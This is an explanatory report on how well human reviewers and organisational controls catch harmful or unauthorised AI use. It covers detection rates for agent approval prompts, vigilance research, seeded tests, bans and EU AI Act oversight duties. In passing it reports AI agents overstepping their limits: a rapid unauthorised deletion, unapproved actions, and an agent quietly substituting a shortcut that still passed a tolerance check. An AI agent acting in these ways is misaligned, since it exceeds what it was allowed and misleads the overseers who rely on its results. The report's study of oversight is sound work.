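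The 0.8 is only an illustration, because the two percentages come from different samples. The 13.6% comes from paid testers in a study, and the 3% comes from customers at work, who may refuse a harmless command because they want something else done. The testers' sensitivity would be about 1.5 if they refused only 0.5% of harmless commands, and zero if they refused 13.6%. In the other rows of the table, both rates come from the same people.

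| Who judged what | Bad cases caught | Good cases wrongly flagged | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's testers, with the refusal rate of ordinary users | 13.6% | 3% | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 63 lecturers, judging whether AI wrote academic texts | 57% | 36% | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Yan's participants, judging a simulated assistant's actions | 59.6% | 5.9% | 1.8 | 0.7 |
| Five frequent AI users, judging whether AI wrote articles | 87% | 6% | 2.7 | 0.2 |

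The lecturers caught four times as large a share of the bad cases as Anthropic's testers, but they also objected far more readily and misjudged more than a third of the human texts. Their higher catch rate therefore doesn't show that they judged better.

Telling reviewers to be more careful may therefore achieve little. If it only makes them more willing to refuse, reviewers with a sensitivity of 0.8 must refuse more than a fifth of the harmless commands to catch half of the dangerous ones, and about half of the harmless ones to catch 80%. In a session with 50 harmless prompts, that is about 11 needless refusals in the first case and 26 in the second, and few people would put up with either for long.

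A reviewer who rarely objects can be acting sensibly. Suppose that one command in 1,000 is dangerous, and that approving it does 100 times as much harm as refusing a harmless one. To minimise total harm, a reviewer should object only when their impression of a command is about ten times as likely to come from a dangerous command as from a harmless one (999 / 100). With a sensitivity (ability to tell dangerous commands from harmless ones) of 0.8, a reviewer who followed this rule would catch fewer than 1% of the dangerous commands. With a sensitivity of 2.5, they would catch 63% of them and refuse only 1.5% of the harmless ones. Some supervisors who approve nearly everything may be reacting reasonably to prompts that give too little information.

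### What an overseer needs

Sensitivity depends largely on what a person knows and can see, and the criterion depends partly on what the person wants. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) cover both in their definition of an effective overseer, which draws on psychology, law, philosophy and computer science. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer must meet four conditions to be effective.

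Causal power is the ability to make a real difference to the system or its effects. A broken stop button doesn't provide it, nor does a right to object that the organisation ignores. Epistemic access means knowing enough to recognise a risk and choose an action that would reduce it. Self-control is the ability to decide on an action and carry it out. Exhaustion can undermine it, as can a job too uneventful for any normal person to stay attentive. Having fitting intentions means wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard for everyone else's interests. A racist who oversees a university admissions system and overrides high rankings for people of colour may meet the first three conditions but not this one.

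Passi and Singh based their own list of conditions on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, where scientists test how well AI agents do ordinary research tasks. In one test, an agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and off. The accepted method is to average each fly's speeds and then average across the flies, but the agent used a single fly to represent the whole group. By chance, that fly was close to the group average, so the answer fell within the scientists' tolerance. The scientists discovered the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

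The lead researcher also described an error that is even harder to see. Some programming languages count the frames of a video from zero and others from one. If an agent moves data between them without adjusting for this, every label is attached to the wrong frame, but the graph still looks plausible.

His first check on such work was to plot the movement of a fly's left and right legs. A fly's legs alternate when it walks, so the two lines should rise and fall in turn. If they don't, something went wrong earlier in the analysis. The plot helps only someone who knows how flies walk, which is a good reason to treat knowledge and observation as separate requirements.

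| What the overseer needs | Sterz and colleagues | Passi and Singh |
|---|---|---|
| To understand the system and the task | Epistemic access | Knowledge |
| To see what the system is doing | Epistemic access | Observation |
| To set its limits beforehand | Causal power | Control |
| To stop, redirect or undo its actions in time | Causal power | Intervention |
| To stay attentive and act on a decision | Self-control | No separate component |
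| To want to reduce the risk | Fitting intentions | No separate component |

Passi and Singh's list is more useful for finding out what a particular agent's display lacks, but it doesn't cover an employee who has secretly installed an agent. That person may understand, watch and control the agent better than anyone else and still not intend to tell the organisation about it. Only the condition of fitting intentions covers this failure.

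The same condition is hard to meet for people who use approved agents. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, point out that the person who supervises an agent is usually also the one who wants its work finished. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict and give the example of a recruitment manager who has to correct an AI system's unfair rankings, but whose main job is to invite only the candidates who look strongest.

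### A manager who can stop an agent but can't read its log

Suppose a manager is rested, wants to do the job well and can stop an agent at any time, but sees only its finished work because she has no access to its log. By Sterz and colleagues' definition she has causal power, self-control and fitting intentions but lacks epistemic access, so she isn't an effective overseer. She also falls short on Passi and Singh's list, because she can intervene but can't observe. They write that a pause button doesn't help someone who can't tell what the agent has done or when to pause it.

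A reviewer who sees only the finished work has zero sensitivity, in signal detection terms, to unauthorised actions that leave no trace in it. If she stops one run in ten at random, she stops 10% of the bad runs and 10% of the good ones. With a stricter criterion, she would stop more of both, in equal proportion.

Giving a manager the agent's log may not be enough for reliable oversight. Passi and Singh describe a system of five cooperating agents that exchanged 90 messages, totalling 7,230 words, to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. A manager who had to read that much for every small task would soon stop reading. She may not need the whole log, since Sterz and colleagues don't require overseers to have complete knowledge, only enough. An alert whenever the agent opens a file outside its folder would give her epistemic access to that risk, though not to others.

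An overseer with a stop button may still be too slow to prevent damage, as the nine-second deletion at PocketOS showed.

The two accounts also differ on blame. Sterz and colleagues argue that moral responsibility requires causal power, epistemic access and self-control, so the manager isn't responsible for failing to stop an action she couldn't have known about, even if her name is on the approval. Passi and Singh describe people in her position as "moral crumple zones", who take the blame for failures that others helped cause. They want the agent's builder and the organisation to share responsibility for oversight.

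She may not know what the agent did, but she knows she can't see its actions, and she has the power to keep the agent switched off until someone gives her a usable view of them. By Sterz and colleagues' conditions, she is still responsible for deciding to sign without one.

### Why attention fails

An overseer may meet all the conditions for reliability at the start of a shift but not by the end. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth asked people to watch a clock hand for two hours and report the occasional jumps of twice the usual distance. They missed more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this decline a loss of vigilance.

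It is less clear how far the vigilance finding applies to approval prompts. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that observers in vigilance studies look for brief signals, whereas a radiologist's image stays on the screen until she moves on. Answering an approval prompt is closer to the radiologist's task because the prompt also waits for a response, while watching a running agent's log scroll past is closer to a vigilance task.

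Boredom seems to make people miss things even when the picture stays in view. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analysed data from 60 people who each looked for a T among L shapes on 1,420 screens. Some participants, chosen at random, had a T on 10% of their screens, and the others had one on 50%. After a quarter of the screens, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the task or something else. They found the T less often when their minds had wandered. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the extra misses in the group with fewer Ts. The study relied on people's own reports and didn't control whose minds wandered, so some of the link could have another cause.

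People are more likely to miss a target when it is rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people look for tools in pictures made of overlapping photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes a similar result from an airport-screening game with 78 illegal items. Players spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time.

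Much of this effect comes from people adopting a stricter criterion for reporting a target. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* summarises experiments in which people who rarely saw a target found fewer of them, raised fewer false alarms and stopped searching sooner when a picture had no target. Cox (2026) describes the same pattern in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*. The reviewer in the earlier calculation, who weighed consequences sensibly, would behave similarly.

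Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Radiologists missed 30% of cancers in ordinary clinical work, where cancer is rare, and 12% of the same cancers in a set of images where it was common. Some misses are only slips, though. When experimenters let searchers correct their last answer, they could catch their own mistakes, which is an argument for giving approvers a few seconds to undo an approval. Searching a picture also differs from reading a command. Anthropic's testers did badly when a single dangerous command appeared among many prompts, as the picture experiments would predict, but Anthropic didn't vary how rare the command was, so the test can't show whether rarity was the cause.

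Automation bias adds to these problems. Sterz and colleagues describe it as using an automated system's output as a shortcut instead of looking for information and thinking it through. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in the 1990s with a simulated flight task. Participants with a very reliable but imperfect computer aid monitored less well than those with no aid. They missed events that the aid failed to point out, and they followed its advice even when other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

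Automation bias is strongest when a system usually works, because it is then rational for people to attend to something else. If nothing goes wrong for a while, this can turn into what psychologists call learned carelessness. Supervisors may therefore catch a smaller share of agents' mistakes as agents improve and make fewer of them.

Relying on automation can also erode the skill that supervision requires. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge identified this "irony of automation" in 1983. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, the more an automated system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when it matters most. They argue in a position paper that this now applies to AI agents. One of the paper's three authors also co-wrote *The Oversight Fallacy*, so the two works don't independently support each other.

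The most direct evidence comes from medicine. After four Polish centres introduced software that highlights possible growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found precancerous growths in about 22% of examinations, down from 28%. The study compared two periods and was not randomised, so other changes may explain part of the fall.

However, using AI doesn't weaken every skill an overseer needs. Practice with language models probably helps people recognise AI-written text. But it did not detectably help programmers find silent defects in an agent's code, whereas programming skill did. Heavy use may help a manager notice that a chatbot wrote a report while weakening the knowledge needed to see that the report is wrong.

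### Which remedies work

Researchers have tried many ways to stop people missing rare targets, and most have failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviews these attempts and adds new experiments. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes a series of seven attempts, one of which worked. The table combines the results.

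| Remedy | Did it reduce the effect of rarity? |
|---|---|
| Make people wait before they can answer | No |
| Show them which parts of the picture they haven't looked at | No |
| Show the picture in two halves, one after the other | No |
| Film them while they search | No, although they found more targets overall |
| Add a second searcher | Yes in one study, no in another |
| Ask which item looks most like the target | Yes, but people then pick something in every picture |
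| Ask the same question, then ask whether that item really is the target | No |
| Insert a burst of frequent targets with feedback | Yes, but with more false alarms in one series |
| Plant extra targets throughout the work | Yes, for the kinds of target that researchers planted |

Several obvious ideas for approval prompts resemble the failures. For example, a button that stays grey for five seconds makes the user wait, but the user may spend that time thinking about something else.

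Airports already use seeded tests, in which they plant extra targets for screeners to find. Software projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a real bag and tells screeners who spot it that the threat was fake. Screeners whose monthly scores fall below a set standard must take more training. Becker and colleagues tested whether planted targets also help people find real ones. In one experiment, 32 students looked for two kinds of letter, and planted targets raised their detection of real targets from 68.0% to 75.6% without a significant change in false alarms.

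To get this improvement, the researchers added 50 planted targets to 150 real searches, which doubled the share of searches with a target from 20% to 40%. If 1% of an agent's actions are bad, reaching 40% would mean planting 650 bad actions for every 1,000 real ones. Planting ten would double the share from 1% to 2%, but the experiments don't show whether such a small increase would help.

In a separate experiment with 160 participants, people got better at detecting only the kinds of target that the researchers had planted. A firm that plants only dangerous deletion commands should therefore not expect its staff to get better at spotting an agent that copies client files. Further results suggest that planting targets helps by making them seem more common, not through feedback alone.

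The mixed results in the table suggest that two readers do not reliably catch as much as they would if their errors were independent. If two people each caught 59.6% of an assistant's overreach, as Yan's participants did, and erred independently, at least one of them would object to 84% of it. The false alarm rate would rise from 5.9% for one reader to 11.5% for the pair. In practice, a second reader who knows that somebody has already approved the work may relax, and some cases are hard for everybody. Anthropic's testers did worst on the commands that the automated check had also missed.

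The case for limiting how much each person reviews rests on weaker evidence. Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, but fatigue may not explain all of the decline. In four workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025), participants had 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. The researchers wanted to learn what overseers need, so they didn't measure whether participants would have caught more errors with fewer answers to check. Dividing the work into smaller pieces may not be enough either. Kunar, Rich and Wolfe (2010) found in *Spatial and temporal separation fails to counteract the effects of low prevalence* that splitting up a search did not stop people from missing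 rare targets.

With fewer, larger checkpoints, people would review one plan or batch of actions instead of 50 separate commands. Passi and Singh argue for deliberate points of friction at which users can inspect or halt an agent's work, but they don't measure the effect. The best sign that larger checkpoints help is that users of Claude Code reject its plans far more often than its prompts, although seldom because of a danger. But reviewers could miss one bad step among 20 good ones. They could be asked to name the riskiest step, as participants in the experiments were asked which item looked most like the target. Those participants began missing targets again once they also had to decide whether the item was the target, so reviewers might notice the right step and still approve it.

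Software can also filter the actions a person sees so that a larger share of them are bad. In Yan's experiment, a model's filtering raised that share from 39% to 70%, but people caught no more than before. Overreach was already common without the filter, though, and the picture experiments suggest that filtering would help more where only 1% of actions are bad to begin with, provided that the filter itself misses few of them.

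Another remedy is to have people commit to a judgement before they see the AI's. A judge who first sees a "high risk" score for a defendant tends to notice the facts that fit it. Sterz and colleagues report that making people think through a case themselves before deciding partly counters this effect, although people then like the system less. Someone supervising an agent could list the files, accounts and people the task should involve, then compare the list with the agent's record. This might have helped the programmers who missed silent defects because they checked the wrong thing. However, some of Yan's participants approved actions that they had earlier ruled out.

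An organisation can also influence the criterion through what it asks people to justify. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who have to file a report whenever they override a system may let errors pass. Requiring a reason for every refusal but not for approvals encourages people to approve. Asking for a short reason before a high-risk approval would reverse this.

Motivation may help too. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that searchers missed fewer rare targets when they were motivated or given false feedback. But an employer who misled reviewers about their performance would probably lose their trust.

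### How many seeded tests are enough

Seeded tests also measure an overseer's detection rate, but a short run of them is weak evidence. If an overseer misses a share *m* of bad cases, the chance that they catch all *n* planted cases is (1 − *m*)ⁿ. With a miss rate of 14% and 20 planted cases, this is 0.86²⁰, or about 5%. So, at the usual 95% confidence level, an overseer who catches all 20 could still be missing up to about one bad case in seven.

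| Planted cases, all caught | Highest miss rate still compatible with the result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | Just under 5% |
| 100 | 3% |
| 299 | Just under 1% |

A single miss raises the number of tests required to show a miss rate under 5% from 59 to 93.

At one planted case a week, testing one person 59 times would take more than a year. A firm could instead test 20 people three times each, but this would measure the team's average and give very little information about any one member, because someone who misses a third of bad cases has a 30% chance of catching three in a row.

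The calculation also assumes that the planted cases are as varied and as hard to spot as real ones, and that people can't recognise them as tests. A person who refuses everything would score 59 out of 59, so the firm also has to count refusals of ordinary actions. With both rates from the same people, it could calculate their sensitivity.

### Does required oversight excuse flawed systems?

Ben Green argued in 2022 that rules requiring human oversight can make matters worse. Sterz and colleagues describe his analysis of 41 policy documents from around the world. Many of these policies allow a risky system to be used if a person supervises it, but there is little evidence that people can do this reliably. The requirement may then serve mainly to legitimise a flawed system. Ironically, organisations often adopt AI to avoid human error and then rely on people to catch the AI's errors. Green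 wants evidence that people can oversee a system before any rule relies on them to do so.

A weak overseer may be no better than none if the overseer's presence leads the organisation to use the system more. Suppose an agent would take 100 harmful actions in a year, and reviewers would stop 13.6% of them. If having reviewers reassures the firm enough to give the agent 16% more work, it takes 116 harmful actions, of which about 100 get through, the same as with no reviewers. With reviewers who catch 60%, the firm could give the agent two and a half times as much work before the benefit disappeared. Green's objection is therefore strongest where detection rates are low.

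Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which operators caught a system's errors, and describe designs that make this easier. In one such design, software produces a set of answers that very probably includes the right one. If the set contains a single answer, the software decides alone. Otherwise, a person chooses from the set. On some tasks, people decide more accurately this way than when they choose from all the possible answers. However, the software needs a fixed list of possible answers, and an agent's possible actions don't form one.

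Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, agree that poorly designed oversight can create an illusion of control, but they distinguish three increasingly demanding tasks: taking over when a system fails, detecting its errors, and combining human and machine judgement so that the pair does better than either alone. Someone who is bad at detecting errors may still be able to take over safely when an agent stops and reports a problem.

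They also argue that oversight needs several layers. In a hospital, a radiologist may correct a single report, a developer may look for a decline in the system's accuracy over many reports, and a compliance officer may order the system's retraining. Similarly, if an approver misses an agent's unauthorised action, a colleague could catch it later by looking for patterns in a month of logs. This weakens Green's conclusion where harm builds up gradually. Extra layers help much less with a leaked client file, because they would discover the leak only after it happened.

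An organisation can apply Green's demand for evidence to itself by testing its own approvers with planted cases. A firm could let an agent read public documents during the tests, then give the agent access to client data only if the approvers catch enough of the planted cases without refusing too much ordinary work. If they don't, the firm has to find another way to limit what the agent can do, and shouldn't describe the approvers to clients as a safeguard.

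## Do bans, approved tools and legal duties of oversight change what is caught?

An organisation whose overseers miss too much unauthorised AI use can ban AI tools, license one for staff, or rely on laws that require human oversight. Any of these might reduce unauthorised use, make it easier to see, or move it to places the organisation doesn't monitor. Counting alerts won't distinguish these effects, because alerts fall both when staff stop using ChatGPT and when they start using it on their phones.

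### How far a ban reduces use

*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) reports a randomised test of a ban, run in July 2023. The researchers paid 720 people on Prolific, a website for recruiting research participants, to summarise medical abstracts. Some received no instruction about language models, some were directly asked not to use them, and some were only asked to write "in your own words". For some people, the researchers also made copying harder by showing the abstract as an image or disabling copy and paste. They then used a classifier, trained on older human summaries and on model-written ones, to estimate how many people had used a model.

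| Instruction | Copying allowed | Abstract shown as an image | Copy and paste disabled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.6% | 21.5% | 24.1% |
| "In your own words" | 28.5% | 19.8% | 19.3% |
| Direct request not to use a model | 24.0% | 15.9% | 15.8% |

Averaged across the three columns, the direct request cut estimated use from about 24% to 19%. The vaguer wording made no detectable difference. Each cell contains only about 80 people, so the individual percentages are uncertain. These workers did one short task for strangers, and employees who could lose their jobs may take a ban more seriously.

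The difference was much larger at the ICML conference, where 22.5% of reviewers who had agreed to the ban admitted using a model, compared with 91.5% of those under the looser policy. Reviewers who disliked AI were probably more willing to accept the ban, so the ban itself explains only part of the gap.

Unenforced written policies seem to do less. *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (He and Bu, 2025) covers 5,114 highly ranked journals and 5.2 million papers from January 2021 to June 2025. About 70% of the journals had an AI policy, but the estimated amount of AI-written text grew at a similar rate whether or not a journal had one. This is weak evidence about bans, because only 27 of the journals prohibited AI, while 3,556 asked authors to disclose it. He and Bu also didn't know when each policy began, so some policies may have been too new to have an effect.

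Their evidence on disclosure is stronger. They searched the full text of 75,172 papers published since 2023 and found 76 that disclosed AI help with the writing. Disclosure was rising, but they estimated that in early 2025 there were still 40 papers with signs of AI use for every one that declared it. Two-thirds of the 76 papers appeared in journals with an AI policy, about the share of journals that have one, so there is little sign that the policies prompted the disclosures.

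Ignorance of the rules doesn't explain all unauthorised use either. HRreview's *Staff turn to unauthorised AI as demand outpaces workplace policies* reports a survey by PagerDuty, which sells AI operations software. Two-thirds of the office professionals surveyed said they had used AI tools at work that they believed their employer did not permit.

### When a ban hides use

Of the 27 Australian infrastructure operators that Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues studied, only one reported no shadow AI. Its manager credited early blocking of all unapproved tools. An interview with the manager can't establish whether the blocking worked or staff used AI on their phones instead, where the manager couldn't see it.

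Managers elsewhere worried about the second possibility. One said that once use moves to personal devices, "we can't see it at all and we can't have those conversations". Another pointed out that staff can photograph their screens.

The Prolific experiment suggests, though from small numbers, that a ban discourages people from admitting AI use as well as from using AI. Thirty-one workers left near-certain signs of AI use, such as an impossibly fast answer or leftover text from ChatGPT's web page, but only 11 admitted it. Averaged across the columns of the table, directly asking workers not to use AI cut admissions from about 10% to 6%, a larger relative drop than in estimated use.

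Obstacles to AI use can also remove evidence of it. In an earlier round with 168 workers and no restrictions, the classifier flagged 55% of the summaries whose writers had copied text and 9% of the others, so copying was a useful warning sign. Veselovsky and colleagues note that disabling it deters some users but makes the rest harder to detect.

*The Shadow AI Catch-22*, by the risk management company DNV, makes a stronger claim, that bans "have not stopped adoption, only driven it out of sight". DNV bases this on two figures. About one in four organisations first responded to generative AI with a ban, and in an MIT study, 40% of companies had bought an official subscription while workers at over 90% regularly used personal tools. But a company without a subscription hasn't necessarily banned anything, and neither figure compares AI use at the same company before and after a ban.

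Whether a ban leaves an organisation better off depends on how much it reduces AI use and how much of the remaining use it moves to private phones. Suppose staff make 1,000 unapproved uses of AI a month, half of them hidden on private phones. If a ban with blocking cuts the total to 750 but 90% of those are on phones, hidden uses rise from 500 to 675. If it cuts the total to 400 with the same share on phones, hidden uses fall to 360. Neither DNV nor the Australian managers give counts that would show which outcome is more typical.

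A ban that covers only company systems can also miss AI use on personal devices. *Governing Bring Your Own AI* (Bello and Hastings, 2026) describes a US community bank where an employee used a personal account and device to upload customers' names, birth dates and Social Security numbers to an unapproved AI application. The bank reported the incident to the US financial regulator, then blocked unapproved AI sites and tightened access to its data. Blocking sites on the bank's network wouldn't stop a similar upload from a private device, but tighter access might, because fewer employees could obtain the data.

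### A model in which a ban achieves nothing

Bello and Hastings also built a mathematical model and conclude from it that prohibition leaves the remaining risk close to the baseline. The model has five levels of governance, from a ban to continuous monitoring with automatic enforcement. Each level uses more of seven kinds of technical control, such as web filters, rules that scan outgoing data and limits on who can open which files.

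One of the model's results is a "gap", the share of the protection offered by AI risk frameworks that an organisation can't enforce. If *T* is the share of the seven controls in use, then

gap = 0.77 × (1 − 0.9 × *T*).

The gap of 0.77 depends mainly on an assumption that organisations can enforce only a quarter of what the frameworks cover when employees use their own accounts. A ban is modelled as a written policy with no technical controls, so it leaves the gap at 0.77. One technical control reduces the gap to 0.67, six reduce it to 0.18, and all seven reduce it to 0.08.

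The finding about bans therefore follows from how the model defines them. A ban enforced with a web filter would count as one control and would no longer be at the lowest level. In the model, a written ban also has no effect on what employees choose to do, whereas the request in the Prolific experiment had a modest effect. Bello and Hastings say that their model shows the direction of effects and is not empirical. They got the same direction each time they varied some of the assumptions, but they explain that the equations guarantee this.

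Canale and Soulis nevertheless cite the model's result to support their statement that prohibition alone does not solve the problem. They may be right, but that result is just the model's assumption restated.

### What happens when staff get an approved tool

The best data on approved tools come from the *Cloud and Threat Report* (2026) by Netskope, which sells software that monitors cloud use. The company analysed anonymised records of millions of users from October 2024 to October 2025, according to SecurityBrief UK's *Generative AI drives surge in workplace data breaches* (2026).

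Okoone's *Shadow AI usage poses persistent security challenges in enterprise settings* reports that the share of AI users with personal accounts fell from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share with company-approved accounts rose from 25% to 62%. The share using both rose from 4% to 9%. When people who use both are counted only once, these figures cover 99% of AI users at the start of the year and 100% at the end.

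| Accounts used | Start of the year | End of the year |
|---|---|---|
| Personal only | 74% | 38% |
| Both | 4% | 9% |
| Company-approved only | 21% | 53% |

Most people with an approved account seem to use only that one, but 16% (4 of 25) also used an unmanaged personal account at the start of the year, and 15% (9 of 62) did at the end.

The share of AI users on personal accounts can also fall without fewer people using them, because the number of AI users grew. Help Net Security's *European AI adoption hits 99% with regulated data driving most policy violations* reports Netskope figures showing that this share fell from 79% to 43% in Europe. Over the same year, the share of all monitored users who actively used AI applications rose from 35% to 65%. If the personal-account shares describe those active users, about 28% of all monitored users were on personal accounts at both the start (0.79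 × 0.35) and the end (0.43 × 0.65), while the share on company-managed accounts rose from about 10% to 47%. On this reading, approved tools accounted for the growth in AI use but did not reduce the number of people using personal accounts.

Some employers permit personal accounts, and Netskope's records cover only the traffic its customers monitor. The data also don't show what happened at individual firms after they bought a licence, so other changes during the year could explain part of the shift.

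Approved tools can make violations easier to catch even if they don't eliminate them. BetaNews' *GenAI data policy violations more than doubled in 2025* reports that Netskope's customers recorded an average of 223 AI-related data policy violations a month, more than twice as many as a year earlier. The number may have risen because staff broke the rules more often or because employers saw more of what they typed. Nine in ten organisations were blocking at least one AI application, so blocking some tools did not prevent violations elsewhere.

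Many employees keep their old tools because the approved one is worse. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* reports a survey by nexos.ai, which sells companies access to AI models. In the survey, 52% of employees said their employer provided approved AI tools, but only 33% said the tools fully met their needs. The Australian managers similarly said that staff kept using public tools where they thought the approved one lacked features, and that some had formed the habit before there was an approved tool. Several operators restricted public tools only after they had supplied a substitute.

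Supplying a tool also increases AI use overall. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 Danish workers in 11 occupations in late 2024. Where employers did not encourage chatbots, supply one or offer training, 41% of workers had used one at work. The share was 57% where the employer only supplied a chatbot, and 93% where it did all three. Only about 6% of the workers' employers prohibited chatbots, so the 41% is not a rate of use under bans. The survey doesn't separate approved from unapproved use. But when more people use an approved assistant, there are more chances for someone to put forbidden data into it, which the employer can detect if it logs prompts or scans uploads.

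The Critter Depot, an online pet retailer with 20 employees, first let staff upload company documents to personal accounts, then moved staff to a monitored company ChatGPT account, according to the payroll company Deel. The retailer can restrict uploads on its own computers, but its chief engagement officer said it has "no way of knowing" what staff upload from their own devices.

### Three checks with one blind spot

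An organisation that can't rely on one check may use several. As an invented example, suppose review catches 14% of a firm's unauthorised AI use, employee reports catch 20% and monitoring catches 30%. If the three checks are independent, the share they all miss is 0.86 × 0.80 × 0.70, or about 48%, so together they catch about 52%.

The total is much lower if the checks catch the same cases. If monitoring also flags everything that reviewers and colleagues notice, the firm catches 30%, the same as with monitoring alone. This can happen when all three checks reveal only use on company computers and miss use on personal phones.

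Most firms are probably somewhere between these extremes. The next table keeps the three overall rates the same but varies the share of uses that no check can detect. The checks are independent for the remaining uses.

| Share of uses hidden from all three checks | Share caught by the three together |
|---|---|
| None | 52% |
| 30% | 47% |
| 50% | 41% |
| 70% | 30% |

When half of the uses are hidden, the checks catch 28%, 40% and 60% of the visible ones. Together they catch 83% of the visible uses, which is 41% of the total. The firm could then improve its result in several ways:

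- A fourth check that catches 60% of the visible uses raises the total from 41% to 47%. However many checks of this kind the firm adds, it can never catch more than 50%.
- A confidential survey or an amnesty that reveals only one in ten of the hidden uses raises the total to 46%, almost as much as the fourth check.
- Persuading half of the people who use private phones to work on company devices raises the total to 62%, with no new checks at all.

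Adding a check helps mainly if it detects something the others miss. Network logs and software inventories, for example, both miss an employee's own script that runs a model on the laptop itself. In Bello and Hastings's model, each added control shrinks the gap by the same amount, so the model doesn't account for this kind of overlap. The model's seven controls all act on the company's own systems, and only those that tighten access to data would limit what reaches a private phone.

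### What the EU AI Act requires of overseers

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as software that selects job applicants or assesses people's creditworthiness. Under Article 14, providers (the companies that develop these systems or put their name on them) must design them so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output.

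Article 26 covers deployers, the Act's term for organisations that use the systems. They must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and give them support. They must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor how the system operates and keep the logs they control for at least six months.

These requirements resemble the conditions for effective oversight that Sterz and colleagues set out. But neither article requires organisations to measure how many errors their overseers catch, so Green's objection to oversight rules still applies. Reviewers who are aware of automation bias may also still fail to resist it.

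Neither article applies yet. Most of the high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but an EU amendment that entered into force on 27 July postponed them (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as recruitment software, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates, such as some medical devices.

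Even then, the duties will work only for systems that an organisation knows it is using, because it can't assign an overseer to the others. Suppose a recruiter pastes 50 CVs into a personal ChatGPT account and asks for a ranking. The firm may well have legal duties as a result, because under Article 25 an organisation that uses a general-purpose system for a high-risk purpose can take on the provider's obligations. But the firm wouldn't find out what the recruiter had done by following Articles 14 and 26.

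Security rules for critical infrastructure have a similar gap. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues point out that these rules assume organisations can identify their systems and observe what they do. An operator can therefore appear compliant while its staff use AI that leaves no record. Bello and Hastings argue that the main voluntary AI frameworks were written for AI that the organisation owns.

### Rules that address unapproved tools

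After the Victorian child protection case, OVIC ordered the department to tell its child protection staff not to use external generative AI text tools. The department also had to block a list of these tools, including ChatGPT, search regularly for new ones to block, and report to OVIC on how well these measures worked. Unlike the AI Act's oversight articles, the order covers tools that the organisation never chose to use and requires evidence of results. But blocking tools on the department's systems does not stop staff from using them on private phones.

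Organisations also seem to act on direct instructions about a named product. DeepSeek, a Chinese chatbot, was the only tool that all 27 Australian operators had blocked, and they did so following government advice. The managers' accounts don't show whether staff stopped using it or opened it on their own devices.
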